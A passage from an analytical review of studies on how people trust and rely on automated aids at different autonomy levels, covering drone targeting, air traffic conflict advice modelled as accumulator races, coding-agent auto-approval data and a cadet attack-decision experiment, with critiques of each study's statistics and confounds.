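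Whether this result is evidence of no effect depends on how small an effect the study could have detected, and Rebensky and colleagues report no power analysis. For a rough estimate, we can compare two conditions and measure the average change in trust in standard deviations of the individual changes. With 41 people and the usual 5% threshold, a change of about 0.45 standard deviations would have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. A change of 0.2 would have only about a one in four chance, and raising that to 80% would take about 200 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the study would usually have detected a difference of 0.7 points on the ten-point scale and usually missed one of 0.3. The result is decent evidence against a large effect of autonomy on trust, but it provides little evidence about a modest one.

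The exclusion of participants is another problem. The researchers dropped two people because of limited English, and six more because their average trust or distrust score was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Trust and distrust were the outcomes under study, so the six may have included the people who reacted most strongly to the drones. The cut-off was also strict. If both scores are roughly normal and independent, about four people in 47 will pass it on at least one score by chance.

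A later master's thesis, Ficke's (2023) *The Examination of Factors that Influence Trust in a Multi-Agent Team Context*, reached a different result after examining 188 missions by 47 people. The data are apparently those of the 2022 paper with the six outliers restored, since the Gaming Research Integration for Learning Lab, which worked on the simulator, lists both works under one project. In Ficke's regression, the advice and consent levels both significantly lowered trust, presumably compared with the manual level, and so did a higher workload. People who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted the drones more.

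Part of the difference may come from workload, because the regression compares conditions as if workload were equal. Consent reduced workload, which should have raised trust and could partly offset consent's other effect on trust in the simple averages. Workload can't explain the result for advice, where it was almost the same as under manual, but the outliers might. Either way, the finding of no significant difference depends on how the researchers analysed the data, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

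In *A Qualitative Analysis of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams (HATs)*, Carmody, Ficke and colleagues (2022) looked at how trust changed as participants moved between the same four levels. Trust increased most when autonomy rose from advice to consent, but it also increased when autonomy fell from veto back to manual. In their explanations, participants most often mentioned errors and false alarms that they attributed to the drones.

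These themes suggest that trust may have depended more on how visible the drones' mistakes were than on autonomy itself. Under manual, the drones gave no labels, so they could not give wrong ones. Under veto, the two wrong labels went straight into the list of solved targets, which participants might never open. Under advice and consent, participants had to open each target to deal with it, so both wrong labels appeared in front of them. The drones were equally reliable at every level, but their mistakes were more visible at the two middle levels, where Ficke found lower trust. However, visible mistakes would not explain the increase in trust from advice to consent, and a proper test would need to count the errors each participant noticed.

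A larger experiment with a different kind of agent also found no steady rise or fall in trust with autonomy. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 450 people use a chatbot that wrote messages for them in a group discussion. The chatbot asked some participants to approve every message, asked others only when a message seemed to contain sensitive information, and never asked the rest. People trusted the agent that asked only about sensitive messages more than the one that always asked (β = 0.49, p < 0.05). Trust in the agent that never asked did not differ significantly from trust in the one that always did, but the sample size was based on a power analysis designed to detect a medium-sized effect, not a small one. Zhang and colleagues attributed the higher trust in the selective agent to people's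 feeling of control, which was greater with that agent even though it asked for approval less often than the one that always asked.

### "Thinks" and "marked"

Rebensky and colleagues also used a behavioural measure of distrust. They counted how often participants photographed a target themselves because they believed a drone had missed it. Participants did this most under advice, followed by consent.

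The statistical evidence for this pattern is borderline. A joint test of trust and distrust was not significant (F(6, 35) = 2.24, p = 0.06), and researchers would normally not run further tests after that result. The paper reports a significant result in the separate test for photographs (F(3, 120) = 2.68, p = 0.039, η² = 0.067), but an F of 2.68 corresponds to a p of 0.05. An F of about 2.87 would match the reported p and η², so the printed F is probably an error.

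The photographs are also a doubtful measure of distrust. The drones missed two targets in every mission, so photographing a missed target was good work. Participants found more missed targets under advice and consent, the same conditions in which they took the most photographs. Rebensky and colleagues count the first result as good performance and the second as distrust, although both may largely reflect the same behaviour. Taking photographs also requires spare time, as they acknowledge, and people who labelled every target by hand had less. Finally, taking a photograph indicates doubt about whether the drones *find* targets, whereas the experiment changed how the drones *labelled* them.

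Rebensky and colleagues suggest that wording may explain the difference. Under advice, people read on the screen that a drone "thinks" a target is an enemy, while under consent they read that the drone had "marked" it as an enemy. The word "thinks" may make people wonder why the drone thinks so, while "marked" sounds like a finished job they can take at face value.

The idea is plausible, since wording alone can greatly affect reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. The contrast between "thinks" and "marked" is much milder, though.

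The drone experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of autonomy, because the two changed together. Every drone that "thinks" left the menu empty, and every drone that "marked" a target had already selected a label. Participants who were more suspicious when the drone gave advice might have reacted to the word, the empty menu or the extra effort of choosing. A proper test would add two conditions, one in which the drone "thinks" but selects a label and one in which it has "marked" the target but leaves the menu empty. If suspicion varied with the word across all four combinations, wording would be the better explanation, and if it varied with whether a label was preselected, autonomy would be.

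The existing data are some evidence that wording alone doesn't explain the results. Participants took more photographs under consent than under veto, even though both used the same "marked" message.

A driving study has a similar confound. Rebensky and colleagues took their trust questionnaire from *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), an experiment in which 32 people rode in a simulated self-driving car, and they cite it as another null result. But the null result was that trust did not differ significantly by whether the car explained its actions (p = 0.482). People did trust the car more when it acted more autonomously, announcing an action and then carrying it out, than when it asked for permission (p = 0.04). The driving study's researchers had expected the reverse, partly because, by their account, the targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues had found more trust in less autonomous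 automation.

However, the autonomous car announced, "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping," while the car that needed permission asked, "Emergency vehicle approaching, pull over and stop?" A car that asks a question may sound less sure of what to do, so the study doesn't show whether people preferred the greater autonomy or the more confident phrasing.

### When doing nothing counts as accepting

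A wrong label that remained at the end of a mission reflects different behavior by the participant in each condition. Under advice, she had picked the label from the menu; under consent, she had clicked to confirm it; and under veto, she may have done nothing.

Under veto, people can leave a drone's mistake uncorrected for different reasons. One person might open half of the 24 labels at random and correct every mistake she sees, while another opens all 24 but recognises only one of the two mistakes. On average, both leave 23 of the drones' labels unchanged and one mistake uncorrected. A third might intend to check the list but spend the five minutes searching the camera views for missed targets. None of the three necessarily trusted the drones more than someone who corrected both labels.

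The simulator marked each target "reviewed" once a participant had opened it, which could have helped to distinguish these cases. Rebensky and colleagues don't report how many targets people reviewed under veto, or how many of the uncorrected mistakes were on reviewed targets. Even those counts would only show that people had opened the targets, and the life-support experiments showed that people can open the necessary information without taking it in.

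The advice and consent levels don't cleanly measure reliance either, because participants never recorded their own label before seeing the drone's. The manual missions could have been a baseline, but the paper doesn't compare how often people mislabelled a target with and without a wrong suggestion from the drone.

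## When people let an aid decide: reliability of 75% against 95%

In the drone experiment, the researchers set how much the drones did. People can also give an aid more influence than its designers gave it. If a user presses whichever key an advisory program recommends without looking at the problem, the program is in effect deciding for her.

*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) examined when people let an aid decide. The experiment used a simulated air traffic control task and aids that were right either 75% or 95% of the time. The aids only recommended an answer, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the experiment varied reliability but not the assigned autonomy. It measured trust and reliance and involved no moral choice.

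People with an aid were more accurate than people working unaided when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching problems without an aid. The 75% reliable aid affected choices and response times less than the 95% reliable aid, and people trusted it less.

People sensibly gave the more reliable aid more weight, but these results don't show how they used the advice. One person might study the aircraft and use the advice to settle close calls, while another looks at little except the advice, and both could be equally accurate. To distinguish these strategies, the researchers used a mathematical model of decision-making that they had already applied to automated advice in an earlier experiment.

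### Will these two aircraft come too close?

That experiment comes from *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021). Participants saw two aircraft on a screen, both at 37,000 feet, on straight paths that crossed. They had eight seconds to judge whether the aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other. In half of the blocks, a label under each aircraft showed the aid's recommendation, "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF", which was right nine times in ten. In the other blocks, the label was a row of hash signs.

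The 24 participants were students and members of the public, not controllers. Each made 2,400 judgements over two days, because for this kind of model, having many decisions from each person matters more than having many people.

| Condition | Accuracy | Mean time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 94% | 2.08 seconds |
| Matching problems without advice | 89% | 2.03 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 2.48 seconds |
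| Matching problems without advice | 89% | 2.02 seconds |

Because the aid was right 90% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 92% (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 73), slightly better than the people alone or the aid alone. If advice from an aid with 75% reliability had the same effects, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out (0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 16 = −0.25 percentage points). Research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* similarly suggests that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability is below 70–75%. People in the later experiment therefore had good reason to let the 75% aid influence them less.

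The payment scheme in the 2021 experiment also discouraged participants from following the aid blindly. They earned one point for each right answer and lost nine for each wrong answer that matched the aid's advice. In a block of 600 judgements, someone who always followed the aid would have been right 540 times and wrong 60 times, for a total of zero points (540 − 9 × 60 = 0). Participants didn't know the exact weights, but the instructions warned them that they would lose substantially more by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting right advice. The results therefore come from people who had a strong incentive to keep checking the advice.

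### A race between two running totals

*Evidence accumulation models* treat a decision as the gradual gathering of evidence until there is enough to act on. The version in both experiments, the *linear ballistic accumulator*, has a separate running total, or accumulator, for each possible answer, here "conflict" and "no conflict". Each accumulator begins at a starting point and rises at its own constant rate. The first to reach its threshold determines the answer.

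The time that accumulator *i* needs to finish is

*t*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ) ÷ *d*ᵢ

where *b*ᵢ is its threshold, *k*ᵢ its starting point and *d*ᵢ its rate. The person's response time is the smaller of the two finishing times plus a *non-decision time*, which covers taking in the display and pressing the key.

For each decision, the model draws the starting point from a uniform distribution between 0 and some maximum, and the rate from a normal distribution without its negative values. This variation is why people sometimes make mistakes on problems they usually get right.

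Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, explain what each quantity is supposed to represent. The average rate reflects how efficiently a person processes the information, so it falls when the evidence is unclear or her attention is elsewhere. The threshold reflects caution, because a higher one makes her slower but more accurate. A lower threshold for one answer than for the other biases her towards that answer. For example, a controller under time pressure may lower both thresholds to speed up, and lower the one for "conflict" further to avoid missing conflicts.

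Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, both accumulators must climb 8 units, and the average rates are 4 units per second for "conflict" and 2 for "no conflict". Ignoring non-decision time, "conflict" finishes after 2 seconds and "no conflict" would have needed 4, so the person answers correctly. On another occasion, the same aircraft might produce rates of 2.5 for "conflict" and 3 for "no conflict", and the person would wrongly answer "no conflict" after about 2.7 seconds.

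### Two ways for advice to enter the race

In the 2021 model, advice can change the rates in two ways. If *m* is the average rate that the aircraft alone would produce for an answer, then

rate for the recommended answer = *m*(recommended) + *E*

rate for the other answer = *m*(other) − *I*

*I* stands for *inhibition*. The person still gathers her evidence from the aircraft, but evidence against the recommendation builds up more slowly, so the aid acts as an adviser. *E* stands for *excitation*. The recommendation is added directly to the accumulator as evidence, so the aid has a share in the decision.

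Here is how the example changes when either effect has a size of 1.5:

| Situation | Rate for "conflict" | Rate for "no conflict" | Answer and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | 2 | "Conflict" after 2.0 seconds |
| Right advice, inhibition | 4 | 0.5 | "Conflict" after 2.0 seconds |
| Right advice, excitation | 5.5 | 2 | "Conflict" after 1.5 seconds |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 2.5 | 2 | "Conflict" after 3.2 seconds |
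| Wrong advice, excitation | 4 | 3.5 | "Conflict" after 2.0 seconds |
| Advice of "conflict" but no look at the aircraft, inhibition | 0 | 0 | No answer |
| Advice of "conflict" but no look at the aircraft, excitation | 1.5 | 0 | "Conflict" after 5.3 seconds |

The last two rows show how inhibition and excitation differ when someone hasn't looked at the aircraft. Inhibition can only slow an accumulator down, so that person never reaches an answer. With enough excitation, the advice alone can produce an answer within the eight seconds allowed.

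Accuracy can't show whether advice works by inhibition or excitation. If both accumulators start at the same level, the one with the higher rate wins, so the chance of an error depends on the gap between the rates. Inhibition and excitation of the same size change this gap by the same amount. If each rate varies with a standard deviation of 1, the person in the example would be right about 92% of the time without advice, 99% with correct advice and 64% with wrong advice, under either mechanism.

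Expected response times differ between excitation and inhibition. Under excitation, right advice should speed people up. Under inhibition, it should leave their speed about the same, while wrong advice should slow their correct answers. The 2021 results fit inhibition, because right advice did not make people faster and wrong advice added almost half a second.

Strickland and colleagues also found stronger evidence for inhibition than for excitation in their fitted model. Dividing each estimated effect by its uncertainty gave values between 9.8 and 13.2 for inhibition, but only between 2.1 and 2.7 for excitation. They concluded that the excitation was probably too weak to produce an answer without any information from the aircraft.

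A reviewer suggested a third possibility, that people read the advice first and give the recommended answer a head start. Giving an answer a head start is mathematically the same as lowering its threshold, so the researchers fitted a version of the model in which thresholds could depend on the recommendation. They found no support for the reviewer's suggestion.

### The 75% aid as adviser, the 95% aid as part of the decision

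The 2021 aid was about as accurate as the participants. Its designers predicted that people might switch to excitation, and perhaps base decisions on the advice alone, if they knew an aid was more accurate than they were. The later experiment supported the first part of this prediction. People mostly used the 75% aid's recommendation as advice, without accumulating evidence directly from it, but they did accumulate evidence directly from the 95% aid's recommendation. Strickland and colleagues describe this as granting the aid a more autonomous influence.

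Direct accumulation can be a reasonable response to a good aid. A person who is right 89% of the time, like the unaided participants in 2021, and who can't tell which of her judgements are likely to be wrong should overrule the 75% aid and defer to the 95% aid whenever they disagree with her. Someone who gives both aids the same weight trusts at least one of them too much or too little.

People may give reliable aids too little influence. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and the researchers compared their performance with what the best possible use of the advice would have achieved. Participants consistently fell short of that level, and they used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. The growing influence of the 95% aid therefore doesn't by itself indicate over-reliance. To establish over-reliance,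 we would need to know whether people followed the aid's wrong advice when they could have recognised the error.

An adviser's record may matter more than whether it is a machine. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* applied the same kind of model to medical advice and found in two experiments that evidence accumulated equally fast whether the advice came from an AI or a human. In the second experiment, the estimated probability that the rate was higher for AI advice was 51%, so a higher rate was about as likely as a lower one.

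The model assumes that a person makes each decision in one continuous process, but in two seconds or more she might read the advice, form a view, and then go back to check. Boag and colleagues report that such models closely fit decisions lasting 2 to 10 seconds. They also cite simulations that deliberately broke this assumption, in which the models still fitted well and gave sensible results. This is reassuring about the estimates, but it also means that a good fit is weak evidence that people decide in one continuous process. Someone who followed the 95% aid without looking on some trials and ignored it on others might be hard to distinguish from someone who gave its advice a moderate weight every time.

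### Does trust explain the difference?

People who accumulated evidence more directly from the advice also tended to report more trust in the aid. Strickland and colleagues suggest that direct accumulation may be one way trust affects decisions.

The 2021 experiment had found no significant correlation between trust and how much right advice helped people or wrong advice hurt them. This is only a mild conflict, because with 24 people and the paper's strict threshold of p < 0.005, a correlation had to reach about 0.55 to count as significant. The measures of help and harm also combined inhibition and excitation, and trust may be related only to excitation.

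People who were helped more by correct advice also tended to be hurt more by wrong advice (r = 0.79). Participants seem to have differed mainly in how much they let the aid influence them, rather than in how well they told good advice from bad.

People who trusted the aid more also let it influence them more, but this correlation is equally compatible with trust increasing reliance and reliance increasing trust. In the 2021 experiment, participants rated their trust only at the end, after 1,200 decisions with the aid. Someone who had relied on it throughout and mostly got the right answer might have given it a high rating for that reason.

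Differences in skill could also produce the correlation between trust and reliance. A participant who is bad at judging distances has good reason to rely on the aid, and she will also trust it more because it is often right when she is wrong. Her poor skill would then cause both her trust and her reliance, and raising her trust further might not change her decisions.

The comparison between the two aids doesn't settle whether trust causes reliance, even though the researchers controlled the aids' reliability. The more reliable aid received more trust and had more influence. Reliability may have raised trust, which then raised reliance, but people may also have noticed the aid's record and changed their trust ratings and their decisions separately. A better test would give two groups the same aid with the same record and change only their trust, for example by describing the aid's developers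 differently. If the more trusting group then accumulated more evidence directly from the advice, that would be much stronger evidence that trust causes reliance.

### Users of coding agents

Air traffic participants could let an aid decide only through how they used its advice, but users of some commercial AI systems can change the level of autonomy in the settings. The best public data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, a program that writes software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Users who turned on full automatic approval let actions run unless they interrupted, so they moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

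Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the program starting and stopping.)

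Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But it didn't measure trust, and it acknowledges that some users may simply have been changing a default they disliked. Selection is another likely explanation. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the program or had little use for it would have dropped out long before then, and the heavy users who remained might have favoured automatic approval from the start.

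People who approve more in advance also interrupt more. This may be partly because a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas under automatic approval she has to interrupt. For the switch to automatic approval to explain the whole rise in interruptions, the interruption rate would have to be about 1% under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9), assuming that the rate within each mode stayed the same and that sessions in both modes had equally many turns. Such a large gap is possible, but it seems more likely that experienced users also watched more closely or attempted harder tasks, both of which Anthropic suggests.

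Interruptions are a poor measure of distrust. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify why users interrupted the program. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the program being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help.

Even a user who trusts a system may have good reason to stop it. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, and interrupting the robot to do the job by hand earned nothing. The best policy was therefore to interrupt whenever the chance of success was below 4/7 (about 57%), however good the robot was on average. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low,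 especially on complex tasks. Some of this relationship is built into the researchers' model, because they inferred trust partly from the interruptions themselves, but the model's estimates did track participants' own ratings.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a later company post, reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with these requests switched off. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval, and it interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the rate measures only how often users agreed. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved those too. Users rejected 39% of the plans the program proposed, so they don't accept everything,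 though a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach.

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky, and the user no longer has to approve every step. For users who never changed the setting, Anthropic chose the agent's greater autonomy. Later figures therefore measure how much autonomy users choose to grant only if they separate people who chose the mode from those who never changed it.

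## Three levels of assistance in a simulated attack decision

The tasks described so far, such as judging whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, had right answers that didn't depend on anyone's values. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had military cadets decide whose lives to risk, and varied how much a computer helped them. If the cadets attacked an enemy, they might kill their own allies, but if they held fire, the enemy would kill some of those allies.

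This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to testing whether people choose the utilitarian option because an aid recommends it. It varied the level of assistance and measured the cadets' choices but not their trust or reliance, so any conclusion about whether they followed the aid has to be inferred from their choices. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study for a new task and point out some of its weaknesses.

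### Thirty-one cadets at a radar screen

The participants were 31 third- and fourth-year cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. They were 22 years old on average and had some knowledge of the law of armed conflict. Each cadet played the operator of an attack drone and looked at a simulated radar display, a grid of 50 by 50 cells. On every trial, 100 light grey cells each stood for a group of ten allies. On two-thirds of the trials, one white cell stood for an enemy. The cadet had up to 15 seconds to press one key to attack or another to hold fire, and then had to confirm or change the choice.

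There were three types of trial. "No Enemy" trials had nothing to attack. "No Risk" trials had an enemy but no ally close enough to be in danger. In "Moral Decision-Making" trials (moral trials, for short), one, two or three groups of allies were within five cells of the enemy, and an attack might kill them.

The level of assistance changed between blocks of trials:

| Level | What the computer showed | What remained for the cadet |
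|---|---|---|
| 0 | A blue outline around the danger zone, after a click on the enemy | Count the allies inside, judge their distance, estimate the losses, choose |
| 1 | The same outline, and a 12-step scale from yellow to red for the risk to allies | Compare that risk with the cost of holding fire, choose |
| 2 | The same outline, and a recommendation to attack or not ("yes" or "no") | Take the recommendation or leave it |

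The preprint calls these levels of "system autonomy", but the computer never attacked by itself. Level 2, the highest, corresponds to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the cadets were in the loop throughout. Level 1 automates more of the information analysis than Level 0, while Level 2 automates the choice between options. Rovira and colleagues examined the same boundary between informing and deciding in their targeting experiment.

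Level 2 gave the cadets a new aid but also removed the risk scale, so comparing it with Level 1 does not isolate the effect of either change.

Each block had 45 trials, 15 of each type, so each cadet made 135 decisions. The preprint doesn't state the order of the blocks. If every cadet began at Level 0 and ended at Level 2, they would have had the most practice when they had the most assistance, and either could explain an improvement at Level 2. If the order varied between cadets, the effects of practice would roughly average out.

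### Seven cases for attacking and seven against

The instructions gave the cadets the figures they needed. Holding fire when an enemy was present would cost the lives of five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy, but allies in the ring of cells right next to the enemy had a 50% chance of dying. The chance fell by ten percentage points with each ring further out, down to 10% in the fifth ring. The expected loss from an attack is therefore

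expected loss = number of allies at risk × probability that they die

and attacking is the better option, by this count, whenever the result is below 5. The groups at risk were always all in the same ring, which gives 15 combinations:

| Allies at risk | Fifth ring (10%) | Fourth ring (20%) | Third ring (30%) | Second ring (40%) | First ring (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, attack | 2, attack | 3, attack | 4, attack | 5, tie |
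| 20 | 2, attack | 4, attack | 6, hold fire | 8, hold fire | 10, hold fire |
| 30 | 3, attack | 6, hold fire | 9, hold fire | 12, hold fire | 15, hold fire |

The computer at Level 2 applied this rule, recommending whichever option had the lower expected loss. It recommended attacking in seven combinations and holding fire in seven others. With ten allies in the first ring, the two options had equal expected losses. The cadets were not told how the computer made its recommendations.

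Over the 15 moral trials, someone who always attacked would lose 90 allies on average, and someone who never attacked would lose 75. Someone who chose the better option every time would lose 59.

The attack rate in the 15 moral trials can't show whether any cadet relied on the aid. The cadets attacked in 54% of these trials, averaged over the three levels. A cadet who followed every recommendation would attack in seven or eight trials (47% or 53%), depending on the tie, but so would a cadet who did the opposite of every recommendation, and tossing a coin would give about the same number on average.

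Salatino and colleagues expected more attacks with more assistance, on the theory that people who feel less responsible attack more readily. The attack rate didn't differ significantly between levels (F(1.78, 46.39) = 2.80, p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the expected losses may have been too easy to calculate in the task, leaving the attack rate near 50% in the moral trials. A simpler explanation is that people who follow an aid that recommends attacking about half the time have no reason to attack more often overall. The result is some evidence against the theory about responsibility, but it provides almost no information about whether the recommendation influenced individual decisions.

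### Fewer than one decision in fifteen

A better measure is the share of choices with the lowest expected loss of allies, which the preprint calls utilitarian choices, in the numerical sense of the term. Here are the averages at each level:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian choices, all trial types together | 94.10% | 92.59% | 95.84% |
| Felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 | 84 | 72 | 59 |

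The level of assistance had a significant effect on utilitarian choices (F(1.76, 47.55) = 8.67, p < 0.001, η² = 0.24). In pairwise comparisons, only Level 1 and Level 2 differed significantly (p < 0.001). Level 0 did not differ significantly from Level 1 (p = 0.17) or Level 2 (p = 0.089).

The share of utilitarian choices was lowest at the middle level of autonomy, so the preprint's discussion oversimplifies in saying that it increased with autonomy. The dip may be due to chance, but the risk scale could also have caused it. The scale showed the risk of attacking but not the harm from holding fire, so cadets still had to work out which colour corresponded to five deaths. A cadet who took orange to mean "too dangerous" would have held fire in cases where attacking had the lower expected loss. If the scale misled cadets, part of the improvement from Level 1 to Level 2 came from removing it.

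The averages also look high because they pool the moral trials with easy ones. Cadets made the utilitarian choice in 99.3% of No Risk trials, where it meant attacking an enemy with no allies nearby, and in 99.2% of No Enemy trials, where it meant not firing at an empty field. They made it in 84.0% of the moral trials.

The preprint's text doesn't give the share for moral trials at each level, but we can estimate it by assuming that performance on the easy trials was the same at every level. The shares are then about 84% at Level 0, 79% at Level 1 and 89% at Level 2. Level 2 is therefore an improvement of 0.8 decisions per block of 15 moral trials over Level 0, and of 1.5 over Level 1.

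Salatino and colleagues suggest that recommendations can influence choices whether or not the situation is morally challenging, because the effect of assistance did not differ significantly between trial types (F(2.36, 63.80) = 2.48, p = 0.08). This is weak evidence. The easy trials were already at 99%, so a recommendation could hardly improve them, and the experiment had little chance of finding an effect there. A p of 0.08 in a sample this small is also compatible with a real difference between the trial types.

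Excluding outliers may also have affected the results. For each measure, the researchers kept only participants within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, and the degrees of freedom imply that the analysis of utilitarian choices included 28 of the 31 cadets. Because the average rate of utilitarian choices was about 94%, the three excluded cadets probably made unusually few of them. They may have misunderstood the task, or they may have been the cadets who most disagreed with the aid's way of counting.

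A cadet could reasonably disagree with the rule, because it gives the same weight to allies killed by the cadet and allies killed by the enemy. Someone unwilling to kill their own side might hold fire with ten allies in the second ring, although the expected loss from attacking is only 4. Someone else might attack with 20 allies in the third ring. If the two groups live or die together, attacking gives a 70% chance that no ally dies, and a cadet could reasonably prefer that to five certain deaths even though the expected loss is 6. Both choices count as non-utilitarian, as would a choice that resulted from a multiplication error.

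Other departures were probably mistakes. The multiplication is easy, but judging distances on a grid of 2,500 cells is harder. With 30 allies in the fifth ring, the expected loss from attacking is 3, and in the fourth ring it is 6, so a cadet who misjudged the distance by one cell would pick the wrong option even with correct arithmetic. Cadets weren't asked for their reasons, so the study can't distinguish these mistakes from principled disagreement.

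### What the choices imply about reliance

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own choice. The switch rate measures this probability. The cadets did not record a choice before seeing the recommendation, so it is unknown in which trials they disagreed with it.

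*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical model for this situation, in which people see a problem and the AI's advice at the same time. The model uses people's performance without advice to estimate how often they adopted the advice and how often they would have given the same answer anyway.

A much simpler version of the same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the cadets. Let *u*₀ be the share of utilitarian choices without the recommendation, *u* the share with it, and *r* the probability that a cadet who would have chosen the other option switches to the recommended one. Then

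*u* = *u*₀ + (1 − *u*₀) × *r*

because the utilitarian choices at Level 2 consist of those that the cadets would have made anyway and those that the recommendation added. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*u* − *u*₀) ÷ (1 − *u*₀)

This is (0.9584 − 0.9410) ÷ (1 − 0.9410), or about 0.29, with Level 0 as the baseline, and (0.9584 − 0.9259) ÷ (1 − 0.9259), or about 0.44, with Level 1 as the baseline. On this reading, the recommendation changed about three to four in ten of the choices that would otherwise have gone against it.

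Including the easy trials hardly changes the estimate, because it shrinks the gain and the room for improvement by nearly the same factor. The estimates from the reconstructed shares for moral trials alone are 0.32 and 0.47.

These figures are illustrations rather than findings. The difference between Level 0 and Level 2 was not statistically significant, so the true value of *r* from that baseline could be zero. The formula also depends on three assumptions that the experiment doesn't test.

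One assumption is that the cadets would have done exactly as well on the Level 2 trials without the recommendation as they did at baseline. The estimate is very sensitive to this assumption because they made so few non-utilitarian choices. If practice alone had raised the share of utilitarian choices from 94.1% to 95.1% before Level 2, *r* would fall from 0.29 to 0.15, so the unstated order of the blocks matters.

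The formula also assumes that the computer's recommendation never led a cadet to abandon the utilitarian option. Some cadets may have resented being told whether to fire, or suspected a trick. Suppose that in moral trials the recommendation led cadets to reject it in 2% of the cases where they would otherwise have agreed with it. To produce the same overall share, it would have had to persuade them in 43% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, rather than 32%. So if some cadets reacted against the aid, the formula underestimates how many others the aid persuaded.

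The hardest assumption to defend is that the recommendation affected choices only when cadets followed it. Suppose a cadet misjudges a distance and is about to attack. The word "no" appears, so she looks again, notices that the allies are one ring closer than she thought, and holds fire. The recommendation prompted her to check, but she didn't rely on it in the sense of letting it decide, because her own calculation determined the choice. Another cadet follows the recommendation without checking. Each makes one more utilitarian choice at Level 2, and both choices count equally towards *r*. Anything else that made the calculation easier in that block, including practice or the absence of a confusing colour scale, would have the same effect on the data.

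Response times provide mild evidence that most cadets continued to examine the display at Level 2. Cadets took 4.6 seconds on average in moral trials, about twice as long as in No Risk trials (2.3 seconds). If many of them had stopped calculating and obeyed the recommendation, their moral decisions should have become faster, but they didn't do so significantly. Assistance affected response time only in No Enemy trials. With 28 people in the analysis, though, a modest saving of time in some trials could easily go unnoticed.

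Tejeda and colleagues had a much better basis for their estimates. Sixty people classified distorted images, with AI advice in some blocks and without it in others. Another 75 gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so the researchers could directly observe how often they switched. The model's estimates for the first group were close to the switching observed in the second. The cadet experiment had no group that could provide this check. In both of Tejeda's groups, people followed the AI more when they were unsure, when the AI's confidence was high and when the AI was more accurate overall.

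Even a record of the cadets' initial choices would not show whether those who switched had deferred to the recommendation or recalculated because of it. Wrong recommendations would help distinguish the two, but the computer at Level 2 never gave one, so the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance either.

An *r* of 0.3 or 0.4 would count as under-reliance by Guo and colleagues' standard, which compares people with a rational decision-maker who knows how good each source of advice is. If that decision-maker only wanted to minimise expected allied losses, they would always follow an aid that never miscalculates. But the cadets didn't know how the aid worked. They also never saw how many people died after a decision, so they couldn't learn the aid's record, and some caution about its recommendations was reasonable.

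Guo and colleagues also argue for measuring mistakes by how many expected deaths they cause. In four of the 15 combinations, the two options differ by only one expected death, whereas attacking with 30 allies in the first ring adds ten expected deaths compared with holding fire. Choosing the worse option counts as one mistake in either case when performance is measured by the share of utilitarian choices. Over 15 decisions, the Level 2 recommendation saved less than one expected life if the 0.8 extra utilitarian choices were all in the closest cases, and about eight if they were in the most lopsided case.

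### Feeling responsible and judging time

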